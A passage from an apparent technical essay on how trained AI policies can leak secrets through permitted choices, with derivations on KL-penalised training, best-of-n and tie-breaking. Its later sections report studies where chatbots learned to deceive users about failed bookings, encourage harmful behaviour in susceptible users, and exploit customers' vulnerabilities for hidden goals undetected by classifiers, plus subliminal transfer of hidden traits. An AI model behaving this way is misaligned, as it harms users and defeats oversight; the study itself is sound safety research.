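They also found that the divergence predicts forgetting whichever method produced the policy. A quadratic curve relating the two accounts for 96% of the variation in forgetting in ParityMNIST (an R² of 0.96) and 71% in language models trained on new tasks. These fits put the starting policy first in the formula; the reverse order gives an R² of 0.93 in ParityMNIST. No measure of how far the network's weights had moved had an R² above 0.58.

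Shenfeld and colleagues were studying forgetting, but their task also shows how a policy's output could depend on a secret. Suppose the secret is which even digit the picture shows. An ordinary digit classifier, which labels a 4 as 4 and an 8 as 8, satisfies the parity rule. If the five even digits are equally common, its label for an even digit reveals 2.32 bits more than parity. A policy that always answers 0 for even digits reveals nothing more than parity, and neither does one that picks among the five even labels at random. All three policies are fully correct and get the same parity reward. Which one training produces depends on the starting network and the labels.

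### Rules about single outputs

A specification could rule out the leak by including a requirement that compares runs, such as observational determinism. *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (2014) describes programs that satisfy observational determinism as immune to refinement attacks. The fourth premise would then be false, and the argument would fail.

Shields cannot express such a comparison while leaving the choice open. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that if a shield allows two policies, it also allows any policy that matches one or the other throughout each possible history. For example, consider a single week in which the assistant sees the calendar and makes one offer. If a shield allows both the assistant that always offers 9:00 and the one that always offers 10:00, it also allows the leaking assistant, which acts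 like the first when there is no visit and like the second when there is one.

The lemma holds because a shield observes one path at a time, while secrecy depends on what would have happened on another path. Heck and colleagues find the same limit for risk. In their example, a system moves at random into one of two states, each with a safe and a dangerous action. The specification allows a probability of disaster of at most one half. A policy that takes the dangerous action in only one state is acceptable, but a policy that takes it in both is certain to end in disaster. No shield can allow the two policies that each take it in one state and also block the policy that takes it in both. To keep the clinic visit secret, a shield would similarly have to be less permissive, for example by allowing only 9:00.

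Written specifications are more flexible, since a sentence such as "keep the owner's medical appointments private" can mean that offers must not depend on those appointments. Whether that meaning has any effect depends on how developers check for it. Zhang and colleagues gave their judges the full OpenAI specification, with one scenario and one response at a time. A judge who sees a polite offer of 10:00, when that slot is free, has no reason to object. Even if the specification requires secrecy, such a test checks it only as a property of single traces, and so would training that relies on the same kind of judgement.

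### Counting the policies that ignore a secret

Suppose the secret has k possible values and the specification permits the same m outputs for each of them. A deterministic policy assigns one permitted output to each value, so there are m^k such policies. A policy that ignores the secret assigns the same output to every value, so requiring policies to ignore it reduces their number from m^k to m.

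With two slots and one yes-or-no secret, two of the four deterministic policies ignore the secret, as in the table of refinements. With eight free slots, 8 of the 64 ignore it, and the other 56 reveal the visit every time. If the secret has ten possible values, there are about 1.07 billion deterministic policies, and still only 8 ignore it. A randomized policy must have exactly the same distribution for every value of the secret, which is an even stricter condition, although many policies come close to meeting it.

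Training does not pick a policy at random from the list, so these figures are not probabilities. A better-known counting argument in AI safety has the same problem. *Scheming AIs* (2023) examines whether models might fake good behaviour during training to gain power later, and one reason to expect this is that goals leading to such behaviour are more common than others. But a common type of goal is a likely outcome only if training does not strongly favour some types of goal over others.

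Experiments on small neural networks show such a preference. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) studies networks that compute a yes-or-no function of seven binary variables, which have 128 possible combinations. If 64 of these combinations serve as training examples, 2⁶⁴ functions fit the examples perfectly, and nearly all of them are useless on the rest. The researchers set a network's weights at random 100 million times and recorded which functions it computed. Individual simple functions came up far more often than individual complex ones. With one choice of initial weights, the probability of a function fell with its complexity about as fast as the number of functions rose, so simple functions as a group had a probability comparable to that of the far more numerous complex ones. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) likewise describes the probabilities of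 individual functions as varying by orders of magnitude.

"Always offer 9:00" is an extremely simple rule, so a preference for simplicity should favour it well beyond its share of the count. But some rules that depend on the secret are also simple. "Offer the slot farthest from any other appointment" takes one line to state, and it changes the offer whenever there is a clinic visit. A preference for simplicity therefore makes a policy that ignores the secret much more likely than one in many millions, but does not make it the expected result. The argument does not depend on these odds, because its conclusion requires only one permitted policy that leaks the secret. The count adds only that ignoring the secret is a real restriction, which the specification does not impose.

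### Policies that break their specifications

A refinement never does anything its specification forbids, but trained models do. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) states that the company's production models do not yet fully reflect it. In tests against the document, OpenAI found compliance rates of 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking, so strictly speaking none of these models is a refinement. The rates do not measure how often everyday replies break a rule, because the tests use a small number of examples to cover as many of the document's assertions as possible. OpenAI gives several reasons for the imperfect compliance, including that training cannot cover every situation and that a model may produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons.

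This objection is correct about the definition, but a policy that sometimes breaks its specification can still leak secrets. An assistant that wrongly offers an occupied slot one week in ten can still signal clinic visits in the other nine. Engineers can also force a policy to comply by using a shield to restrict its actions. Carr and colleagues found that shielded agents behaved safely throughout training, while unshielded agents sometimes acted unsafely even after training. A shielded policy is a true refinement with respect to avoiding bad states, but it can still leak secrets because the shield blocks only actions that would break the rules.

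A model that scored 100% on such tests could still give the secret away, so the argument holds as a claim about the limits of compliance. The objection does affect priorities, because if a model often breaks its rules outright, its owner may have more to fear from a reply that simply mentions the clinic.

### Policies that choose at random

The textbook examples of the paradox replace an open choice with a fixed rule, but trained policies usually keep some randomness, so training need not remove any traces. For example, the nearest correct policy in ParityMNIST keeps all five labels possible. Some guarantees depend on this randomness. When a specification requires an agent to reach a goal as well as avoid danger, Carr and colleagues' theorem covers only policies they call fair, such as those that give every allowed action a positive probability. If the assistant in the meeting example does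 the same, all four traces remain possible and generalized noninterference holds.

Judging a language model by its possible traces is not useful when almost any reply is possible in any situation. This is the case unless the sampling method cuts off the least likely tokens, because the model gives every token some probability. The model would then count as keeping every secret, since the same replies are possible whatever the secret is, and as breaking every prohibition, since forbidden replies are possible too.

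The comparison works better if we treat the specification as a set of permitted policies, each with its own probabilities, much as Heck and colleagues define safe policies by their probability of reaching a bad state. The second premise then holds for random policies too, because the set contains every way of dividing probability between 9:00 and 10:00 in each kind of week, and training returns one of them. That policy may be an even split in all weeks, or it may be the strongly biased assistant, which leaks 0.53 bits while keeping every trace possible.

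Randomness thus makes the leak a matter of degree instead of a certainty, and repeated offers can undo much of the protection. Giving a shield access to the probabilities does not help. The shield in Heck and colleagues' framework has this access, so it could detect that the assistant is 90% likely to offer 10:00 in a week with a visit, but it still could not determine what the assistant would have done without the visit.

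### Secrets that a model never receives

The third premise is the easiest to deny, because a system can leak only what reaches it. *Formal approaches to information hiding* reports that researchers in several fields regard schedulers with access to all information as unrealistic, since no component of a real system has such access. Language models are similarly limited. OpenAI notes that an assistant can rely only on what it can observe in the current interaction and rarely knows the user's full situation.

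Information theory makes the point exact. Let X stand for everything the policy receives, and suppose that its random draws have nothing to do with the secret S. Then its output O satisfies

I(S; O) ≤ I(S; X)

so the output cannot tell an observer more about the secret than the input contains. An assistant that receives only a list of free slots, in a calendar where clinic visits do not affect which slots are free, cannot leak the visits however its developer trains it. For such a system the argument fails completely.

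It applies when the task gives the policy sensitive information, and useful assistants tend to have a lot of it. Products built on language models include memory and custom instructions, so what a user mentioned in one conversation can be part of the input to another. Training can also reward a policy for retaining information. In a sketch by Carr and colleagues, an agent sees either orange or blue early on, and much later it has to take a different action depending on which it saw. A policy that has learned to keep track of the past in this way can use any part of it, including parts irrelevant to the task. Removing the secret helps only if its proxies are removed too, as the taxi bookings showed.

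### Narrowing a base model

The last objection is that training doesn't start from the specification. A programmer who refines a specification starts with the behaviours it permits and removes some. Developers of language models start with a base model, which produces much that the specification forbids, and shift its probabilities. OpenAI calls its specification "an interface, not an implementation" and writes it mainly for people. It usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead of the current models, and when a model departs from the text, the company may change either the model or the text.

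Refinement, however, is a relation between a finished system and a specification, and it holds or fails regardless of how the system was made. A program can meet a specification that its programmer never read. The specification also has some influence on training. Zhang and colleagues point to methods such as constitutional AI, in which written principles directly shape the training signal.

The objection does change where an auditor should look for the source of a leak. The usual objective for reinforcement learning rewards good outputs and penalises distance from a reference policy, normally the model before fine-tuning. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that the optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward, so two offers that earn the same reward keep their relative probabilities. An assistant that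 already tended to offer later times in clinic weeks would then keep that habit. An assistant trained by supervised fine-tuning would instead take its habits from the demonstrations. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds a similar contrast in a theoretical model, in which reinforcement learning strengthens all the base model's valid strategies and supervised fine-tuning strengthens only those in the demonstrations.

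Later work complicates this contrast. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) found that supervised fine-tuning causes much less forgetting at lower learning rates and smaller batch sizes. On a tool-use task, these settings reduced the gain in new skill by about one percentage point and preserved about nine points more of the old skills. Training on a model's own outputs does not guarantee closeness to the base model either. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) proves that one such method, which uses a copy of the model with extra context as the teacher, generally drifts farther from the base model than is necessary for the same success rate. The choice of training method is therefore weak evidence about which permitted policy results. An auditor has to check the base model, the training data and the finished policy for dependence on the secret.

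## How optimisation ties a permitted choice to a secret

Training can produce an assistant whose choice of offer reveals clinic visits, even if nobody wants it to. One offer may earn a slightly higher reward in weeks with a visit, or the reference policy may already treat those weeks differently. Both offers may also earn the same reward in every week, in which case the choice between them depends on accidents of training. When training penalises distance from the reference policy, its objective has an exact solution, which shows how much a perfectly trained assistant would leak.

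### The optimum of penalised training

Let r(y, s) be the reward for output y when the secret is s, and hold everything else about the situation fixed. For each value of s, training looks for the policy π that maximises

Σ π(y|s) r(y, s) − β D(π(·|s) ‖ π_ref(·|s))

The first term is the expected reward. The second is the KL divergence from the reference policy, multiplied by β, which sets the strength of the penalty. The formula uses natural logarithms, so the divergence is in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). According to Lambert, most implementations of reinforcement learning from human feedback still used this penalty in 2026.

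Dividing by −β turns the problem into minimising

Σ π(y|s) [ln(π(y|s) / π_ref(y|s)) − r(y, s)/β]

Now define

π*(y|s) = π_ref(y|s) exp(r(y, s)/β) / Z(s), where Z(s) = Σ π_ref(y|s) exp(r(y, s)/β)

Dividing by Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to one. With this definition, the quantity to minimise equals D(π ‖ π*) − ln Z(s). Since Z(s) does not depend on π, only the KL divergence needs to be minimised. It is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so the optimum is π*.

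If neither the reference policy nor the reward depends on s, nothing on the right-hand side of the formula does either, so π* is secret-blind. A reward's dependence on the secret affects the offers only if it changes the differences in reward between them. If every offer earns 0.5 more in weeks with a visit, the extra factor appears in both the numerator and Z(s) and cancels.

### A bonus of one hundredth

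Suppose the reference policy is equally likely to offer 9:00 or 10:00 in any week, and the owner has a visit in half of all weeks. The reward includes a bonus of 0.01 for offering 10:00 in a week with a visit or 9:00 in a week without one. Such a bonus could easily arise by accident. For example, a reward model, a network trained to predict people's ratings, might learn it from an owner who likes later starts in weeks with a visit.

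By the formula, the optimal assistant collects the bonus with probability 1/(1 + exp(−0.01/β)).

| Penalty strength β | Offers that earn the bonus | Leakage in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.002 |
| 0.01 | 73.1% | 0.16 |
| 0.001 | 99.995% | 0.999 |

The bonus is the same in all three rows, but the leak differs because it depends on the ratio of the bonus to β. A developer who noticed a difference of 0.01 in the reward and dismissed it as negligible would be right in the first row but badly wrong in the last.

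The middle row is close to values in current use. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) sets β to 0.01 for generating images and 0.02 for editing them, with a reward based on yes-or-no judgements. If success earns 1 and failure 0, the bonus in the example is a hundredth of the reward for success, and at β = 0.02 it would leak 0.04 bits. Values of β from different projects are comparable only if their rewards are on the same scale. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) reports that some researchers drop the penalty. Without it, the optimal assistant collects every bonus, however small, and reveals the visit every time.

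### A dependence inherited from the reference policy

Now suppose the reference policy depends on the clinic visit but the reward does not. The reference policy offers 10:00 in 90% of weeks with a visit and 10% of weeks without one, which leaks 0.53 bits. The odds of 10:00 against 9:00 are 9 to 1 with a visit and 1 to 9 without. Training multiplies both odds by the same factor, so the odds with a visit remain 81 times the odds without one for any such reward and any β.

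The leakage in bits can still change. If the reward favours 9:00 strongly enough to cut the odds of offering 10:00 a hundredfold in both kinds of week, the assistant rarely offers 10:00, and the leakage falls to about 0.04 bits.

Leakage can also rise. A cruder reference policy might offer 11:00, which is never free, 80% of the time in every week, and divide the remaining 20% between 9:00 and 10:00 with the same bias as before. An offer of 11:00 reveals nothing, so this policy leaks only 0.11 bits. If training then rewards free slots, and β is small enough that the assistant almost stops offering 11:00, nearly all the remaining offers are informative and the leakage rises to 0.53 bits. The assistant now follows its specification more closely but reveals five times as much, even though the reward did not refer to the clinic.

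A biased reference policy has the same effect as a biased reward. Replacing it with a uniform policy and adding β ln π_ref(y|s) to the reward for each offer would leave the optimum unchanged. The 90% bias is equivalent to a bonus of 0.22 at β = 0.1, and 0.022 at β = 0.01. An equal bonus for the opposite offers would cancel the bias.

### When every permitted offer earns the same

In the parity task, every way of dividing probability among the correct labels earned the maximum reward. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) proves the same for any reward that only distinguishes correct from incorrect outputs, provided there is no penalty. In theory, even a very weak penalty breaks the tie. Dymetman shows that as β approaches zero, the optimum approaches the reference policy with its incorrect outputs removed and the probabilities of the rest scaled up. In the 11:00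 slot example, that policy is the assistant that leaks 0.53 bits.

Without a penalty, the course of training determines which of several equally rewarded answers the policy favours. Lochab and colleagues study GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common method that samples a group of answers to each prompt and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. A correct answer that is already more common is sampled more often, so each update raises its probability more, and it is then sampled even more often. An answer with a probability of 1% has about an 8% chance of appearing in a group of eight, and each time it is absent, it loses a little probability to the answers that did appear. In a small simulated task with three correct outputs, a policy that started with equal probabilities ended up concentrated on one of them, and chance determined which.

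If an assistant stores separate probabilities for weeks with and without a visit, and starts with both offers equally likely, chance picks a winner in each kind of week independently. Half of all training runs would end with different winners, and those assistants reveal the visit every time. With eight free slots, seven runs in eight would end this way. The previous section counted 8 of 64 deterministic policies that ignore the visit, and for this assistant that fraction is also the probability that training produces one of them.

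The drift operates only while the assistant still makes mistakes. GRPO compares each answer with the average of its group, so a group made up entirely of permitted offers produces no update, and an assistant that never offers an occupied slot would keep its probabilities. A developer can also specify how to break the tie. Lochab and colleagues add a penalty for dividing probability unevenly among correct answers, which makes the even division the only optimum. If the same slots are free every week, a policy that divides probability evenly among them is secret-blind.

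*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards a single answer to the objective of maximising expected reward itself. On this account, a KL penalty opposes the pressure without removing its cause, and developers have to tune the penalty carefully.

The extreme case of a tie is a reward unrelated to the output, under which all policies do equally well. Training with such a reward can still change a model a great deal. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews experiments in which random rewards raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model for mathematics, by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Models from the Llama and OLMo2 families improved little or got worse.

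Researchers disagree about why random rewards improve Qwen2.5-Math. One explanation is that clipping, a limit on the size of each update, amplifies the model's existing habit of reasoning in code. Another is that the model had seen the test during its original training. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct 54.6% of the test, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. If it had seen the test, the gain exaggerates what it learned about mathematics, but random rewards still changed its answers. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) suggests that small updates may change which of its existing behaviours a model uses, although it does not test this. It also reports that Qwen2.5-Math improves when it trains on mathematics problems with random rewards, but shows little or no improvement when it trains on general conversations.

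*The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) found that an agent's preferred action can keep changing after its performance has stopped improving. It studied agents that learn Atari games by estimating the value of each action and taking the one with the highest estimate. A single update changed the preferred action in about 9% of states for one type of agent and 6% for another. The median guess among more than 50 practitioners was that it would take 1,000 updates to change the preferred action in 10% of states. Late in training, when scores had levelled off, each update still changed it in about 5% of states.

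If two offers have almost the same estimated value, such an agent may happen to prefer 10:00 in clinic weeks and 9:00 in others when training stops. In one of Schaul and colleagues' tests, a learning method that widens the gap between the best action and the next best reduced the churn, which supports this concern. However, most changes were not between actions with the same effect, so churn is not just tie-breaking. The churn rates also do not carry over directly to language models, which usually sample their outputs at random instead of always choosing the highest-scoring one.

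### Whether every optimal policy must respond

Every reward-maximising assistant must use the secret if matching it earns a bonus, but using it is optional if the choices earn equal reward. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) formalises this distinction by defining a response incentive. A policy responds to a variable if intervening on the variable would change the policy's decision in at least one case, and the variable has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it.

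They also give a test that requires only a diagram with arrows from each cause to its effects. Arrows into the decision show what the policy observes. The analyst deletes the arrow to the decision from any observation that adds no information about the reward once the decision and the other observations are known. If a path of arrows still leads from the secret to the decision, the diagram allows a response incentive. Otherwise, at least one optimal policy does not depend on the secret.

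Their main example is a university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. In the diagram, race influences which high school a student attends and the school influences the grade, but gender influences neither. The predictor never observes race, but an accurate predictor has to use the school, so it responds to race through the school. It observes gender but has no incentive to respond to it. If the university removes the school from the inputs, the incentive to respond to race disappears. This is the earlier taxi problem, in which the assistant follows the owner's bookings instead of her clinic visits.

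For the meeting assistant, there are three possibilities:

- If neither the visit nor anything it influences reaches the assistant, no policy can respond to it.
- If the assistant sees the visit but the reward depends only on whether the slot is free, some optimal policies respond and others don't.
- If the reward includes the bonus, every optimal policy responds.

An auditor who finds no response incentive has therefore shown only that some optimal policy ignores the secret, and training may still return one that doesn't. The diagram also doesn't show how strong an incentive is, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge, so bonuses of 0.01 and 100 produce the same diagram.

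Their framework treats the reward as a function of what happens, so a KL penalty does not fit into it directly. With a penalty, there is only one optimal policy. If the reference policy depends on the visit and the reward does not, the optimal policy also depends on the visit, even though a diagram of the reward alone would show no incentive for this.

### Two limits on the leak

Cundy and Ermon (2020), in *Privacy-Constrained Policies via Mutual Information Regularized Policy Gradients*, use the same measure of leakage for a virtual assistant that sends emails and makes appointments. The measure assumes that the observer knows the policy, and they point out that an observer with less knowledge or computing power cannot learn more. Two bounds on leakage follow from the training objective.

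The first applies to any policy, optimal or not. Let q be a secret-blind policy, and let π̄ be the trained policy's average over all values of the secret, so π̄(y) is how often it gives output y overall. Then

Σ p(s) D(π(·|s) ‖ q) = I(S; O) + D(π̄ ‖ q)

The last term cannot be negative, so the leakage is at most the average KL divergence from q, and a small divergence guarantees a small leak. In the table of bonuses, the assistant offers each time equally often overall, as the uniform reference policy does, so the last term is zero and the leakage equals the divergence. But a large divergence does not prove a large leak. The assistant that always offers 9:00 diverges from the uniform policy by one bit and leaks nothing.

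The guarantee holds only if the reference policy q is secret-blind. For a real assistant, q is usually a model that reads the same calendar. Staying close to q then doesn't guarantee that the visits stay secret, because q has zero divergence from itself and may reveal every visit.

Divergences also add up over a long output. A language model that stays within 0.001 bits of a secret-blind policy at each token could still leak half a bit in a 500-token reply.

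The second bound concerns the optimum of penalised training. Suppose the reference policy is secret-blind and changing the secret from s to s′ changes the reward for any output by at most Δ. In the formula for π*, the numerator then changes by a factor of at most exp(Δ/β). So does Z(s), which is a weighted average of such terms. At worst the two changes reinforce each other, so

π*(y|s) ≤ exp(2Δ/β) π*(y|s′)

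With the bonus of 0.01 and β = 0.1, no offer can be more than 1.22 times as likely in one kind of week as in the other. One offer can therefore never make a colleague who starts at 50% more than 55% sure of a visit. The limit rises to 7.4 times at β = 0.01 and to about 485 million times at β = 0.001, which is too high to give any protection.

The factors in the example are only the square roots of these limits because the reference policy is uniform. If the reference policy almost never offered 10:00, the factors would nearly reach the limits. At β = 0.01, a 10:00 offer would then be almost 7.4 times as likely in a week with a visit as in a week without one, though it would be rare in both.

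*KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) proves this inequality for a secret in the training data, such as one person's rating. Differential privacy requires that changing one record in a dataset have little effect on the probability of any output. The clinic visit is part of the assistant's input instead, but the algebra is the same. The paper also notes that repeated sampling weakens the guarantee, because the exponent grows in proportion to the number of samples. At β = 0.1, ten offers that depend on the same secret raise the limit from 1.22 to 7.4.

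### Choosing the best of several drafts

Developers can also use a reward without changing the model. In best-of-n selection, the reference policy produces n outputs and the system keeps the one with the highest reward. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the resulting policy is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n nats away from the reference policy. Earlier papers had treated this expression as the exact distance.

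It also limits the leakage when the reference policy is secret-blind, by the first bound. The limit is 0.28 bits for n = 2. In the meeting example, the system draws two offers from the uniform policy and keeps one that earns the bonus, if either does. It earns the bonus three times in four, so the leakage is 0.19 bits.

| Drafts n | Offers that earn the bonus | Leakage in bits | General limit in bits |
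|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 93.75% | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| 16 | 99.998% | 0.9997 | 2.65 |

With 16 drafts the limit is useless here, because it is higher than the one bit the secret contains. It matters more for an assistant that holds many secrets. With 1,000 drafts, the limit is about 8.5 bits per reply.

The size of the bonus does not affect these figures, because best-of-n selection uses only the ranking of the drafts. A bonus of one millionth would leak exactly as much as a bonus of 0.01. A small enough incentive has almost no effect in penalised training, but best-of-n selection acts on any difference the computer can detect.

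### Why a mixture leaks less than its members

The assistant with the hidden coin is a 50/50 mixture of two simpler assistants who follow opposite rules for signalling a visit. Each simpler assistant leaks one bit to a colleague who knows which rule is in use, but the mixture leaks nothing to a colleague who can't see the coin.

This is an instance of a general rule. For a fixed distribution of the secret, leakage is convex, which means that a mixture of policies never leaks more than its members do on average. An observer who is told which policy produced each output learns the average of the separate leaks. An observer who isn't told can't learn more than that, because the first observer could always ignore the extra information.

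Mixing can therefore protect a secret if people use the mixture itself. An assistant that follows the fully dependent rule half the time and tosses a fair coin the other half leaks 0.19 bits, although its two parts leak half a bit on average. But training may produce only one member of the mixture, which removes the protection that mixing gave.

Testing the permitted mixture therefore understates what its members can leak. Suppose a developer trains 100 assistants from different random starting points, and accidents of training determine how each one breaks the tie. If she pools their offers, she may find no relation to the clinic visits, because some assistants signal a visit by offering 10:00 and others by offering 9:00. She has to test each assistant separately, over enough weeks to recognise its rule.

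Convexity also makes the worst case easier to find. If a specification permits certain outputs for each value of the secret, with any probabilities, then some permitted deterministic policy leaks at least as much as every other permitted policy. In the meeting example, checking four deterministic policies is enough. With many secret values and outputs, there are too many to check.

### Where the derivations fail

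The formula for π* assumes that training reaches the optimum and that the policy can take any form, but neither assumption holds for a neural network. Dymetman illustrates the second problem with a model that writes sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is correct if its first and last symbols match, so nine of the 27 are correct. The model chooses the last symbol without access to the first, so it cannot reproduce the theoretical limit, which keeps all nine correct sequences in their original proportions.

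As the penalty weakened, this model concentrated on sequences it could get right by copying the previous symbol. At β = 0.2, the sequences 000, 111 and 222 had 97% of the probability. At β = 0.1, 000 alone had 97%. In theory, the six correct sequences other than 000, 111 and 222 should have kept about 49%. A model with access to the first symbol also collapsed when the penalty was weak, because gradient descent did not find the optimum. Training can therefore favour whichever of the tied outputs is easiest to learn, even when the reference policy should break the tie.

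The leak may be smaller than the formula predicts if training stops before the assistant learns to collect the bonus of 0.01. It may be larger if the assistant settles on a fixed offer for each kind of week when it should have kept an even split between two offers.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues show how to extend the second bound to imperfect training. If every output's probability is within a factor of exp(e) of its optimal value, the exponent grows from 2Δ/β to 2Δ/β + 2e. However, finding e requires knowing the optimum. For a language model, this means computing Z(s), a sum over all possible replies, which is impractical. The first bound avoids this problem because it uses only the divergence of the policy that training produced.

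The derivation also solves each situation separately, but a network uses the same weights for all of them. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) studies the side effects of sharing weights. Training on one batch of examples changes the network's outputs in situations outside the batch, and errors in its value estimates and in its choices of action make each other worse.

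A secret can therefore influence an offer even if the reward for that offer does not depend on it. Suppose the same assistant also plans the owner's day and is rewarded for keeping the morning free when she has a clinic visit. It may carry this habit over to its replies to colleagues. Shared weights can also make offers depend less on the secret. If the network represents weeks with and without a visit in nearly the same way, an accident that favours 9:00 in one kind of week will tend to favour it in the other, so the winning times will differ less often than if each were settled by independent chance. The formulas do not determine which effect is stronger in a particular network.

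## Experiments in which hidden information decided a permitted choice

In theory, training can tie a permitted choice to a secret through the reward, through the reference policy, or through an arbitrary choice between equally rewarded outputs. To tell whether an experiment demonstrates one of these routes, a reader needs to ask four questions about it:

- What was the system permitted to do?
- What information was hidden, or should have made no difference?
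- Who could read that information from the output?
- Does a comparison show that training caused the dependence?

The last question is often the hardest to answer because a model may already have the habit before fine-tuning or may follow an instruction in its prompt.

### Ratings from susceptible users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) trained chatbots on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with safety training. In each round the chatbot answered simulated users, a language model rated the answers as those users would, and training made well-rated answers more likely. In one setting, a user tells a therapy chatbot that he is tempted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. The chatbot also receives a description that implies either that the user is gullible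 and depends on the chatbot or that he makes his own decisions. Susceptible users reward encouragement, and the others reward sound advice. A user's susceptibility should not decide whether he gets harmful advice.

After training, the chatbot encouraged susceptible users and gave everyone else appropriate advice, even when only 2% of users were susceptible. Training appears to be the cause, because the original model gave almost no harmful advice in this setting, and the trained model answered differently when the researchers gave it two descriptions that differed only in the user's character. This happened even when the descriptions did not call anyone gullible.

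This is a strong form of the reward route. The chatbot can earn the maximum reward only by treating the two groups differently, so every optimal policy depends on the trait. The dependence is also hard to notice in averages. A trait that 2% of people have carries only 0.14 bits of entropy, so even a policy that always revealed it would leak at most 0.14 bits per reply. On public tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the chatbot trained with 2% susceptible users scored like the original model. Adding safety data to the training improved scores on such tests but did little to reduce the harmful advice, even when it made up as much as 75% of the total data.

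Any sensible specification for a therapy chatbot forbids encouraging drug use, so this policy is not a refinement of one. Another of Williams and colleagues' settings comes closer to an example of refinement. A user asks for a flight, and the booking tool returns an error that only the chatbot can see. Trained on ratings alone, the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the false claims stopped, but the chatbot learned to discourage the user from travelling, for example by asking whether he really wanted to go to New York in such weather. That question breaks no obvious rule, and the filter often let such remarks through. However, every booking in this setting fails, so the experiment does not show whether the chatbot would ask the same question after a successful one.

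All these users were simulated, but Williams and colleagues reply that the result needs only a small minority of real people to rate answers this way. Some evidence suggests that real ratings are biased. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes a production chat system, reports that users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, and often skipped it after a clarifying question. The developers judged predicted thumbs-up ratings unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning. They did not report that their system had singled out susceptible users.

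Instructions can also lead a model to single out vulnerable people. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, tested 15 models as customer-service assistants on 540 everyday decisions with two options each. They recorded which option a model recommended on its own, then made the other option a sales goal in instructions hidden from the customer. Each customer either disclosed a vulnerability, such as being short of money, or said the opposite. Without a sales goal, one assistant recommended a $420 refund over a $150 voucher in all 20 trials. When given the goal of promoting vouchers, it told a customer with little money to take the voucher because things were tight.

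Twelve of the 15 models used a customer's distress or lack of money to push the hidden goal. Among the nine open models, the goal raised the share of replies that did this by 10.4 percentage points more for customers who were short of money than for those who said money was no issue. The difference for distress was 6.7 points. But the models exploited customers who said they understood a lot slightly more than those who said they understood little, and GPT-6.1-sol pushed the goal in at most 2.1% of replies.

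The comparison shows that the instruction was the cause. Jiang and colleagues did not vary the models' training, so their study doesn't show where the readiness to use a customer's troubles comes from. It does show that an outsider can tell little from one conversation. Classifiers trained to recognise exploitative replies did so with 79% accuracy. But when the assistant had instructions to hide its goal, classifiers trained only on openly stated goals could hardly detect whether an operator had set one.

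### Number lists that carry a preference

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described what they called subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's preferences from data that never mentions them. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. They instructed a teacher model to love a certain animal and asked it to continue lists of numbers between 0 and 999. They discarded every answer that was not a correctly formatted list of numbers, then fine-tuned a student on 10,000 of the remaining lists. The student started as the same model as the teacher, without the instruction. A control student got the same training on lists from a teacher without the instruction.

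When the researchers asked the students for their favourite animal, many named their teacher's favourite more often than the control did, but students whose teachers favoured elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control. The effect was stronger for politicians. One student based on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, mentioned Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. Students based on another model, Ministral, showed almost no effect.

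The teacher could write any numbers, and the hidden information was its instruction. The control student differs only in the source of its lists, so the lists must carry information about the instruction. Yet a simple classifier could barely tell the two kinds of list apart, scoring 0.53 where guessing would score 0.5.

The effect was stronger when the teacher chose single digits than when it chose numbers from 0 to 999. Van der Weijden and colleagues had expected it to be weaker, because a single digit can carry at most 3.3 bits, while a number from 0 to 999 can carry at most about 10. They suggest that the signal is less spread out when the teacher has fewer numbers to choose from.

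#### Why the student needs the same starting model

Cloud and colleagues also proved that if the student and teacher started from the same weights, a single, sufficiently small training step on any output of the teacher moves the student's weights towards the teacher's on average. Chauhan and Shah (2026) state the theorem this way in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*.

A simplified case shows why. Suppose the teacher has moved from the shared weights by a small step Δ. For some input, let J be the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student reduces the squared difference by gradient descent with learning rate η, its own step is proportional to η JᵀJΔ. The product of this step with the teacher's is

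Δᵀ(η JᵀJΔ) = η ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the input was. If Δ was itself a gradient step towards some goal, the student's step cannot set that goal back either, to a first approximation. A student with different starting weights has a different J, and the guarantee disappears.

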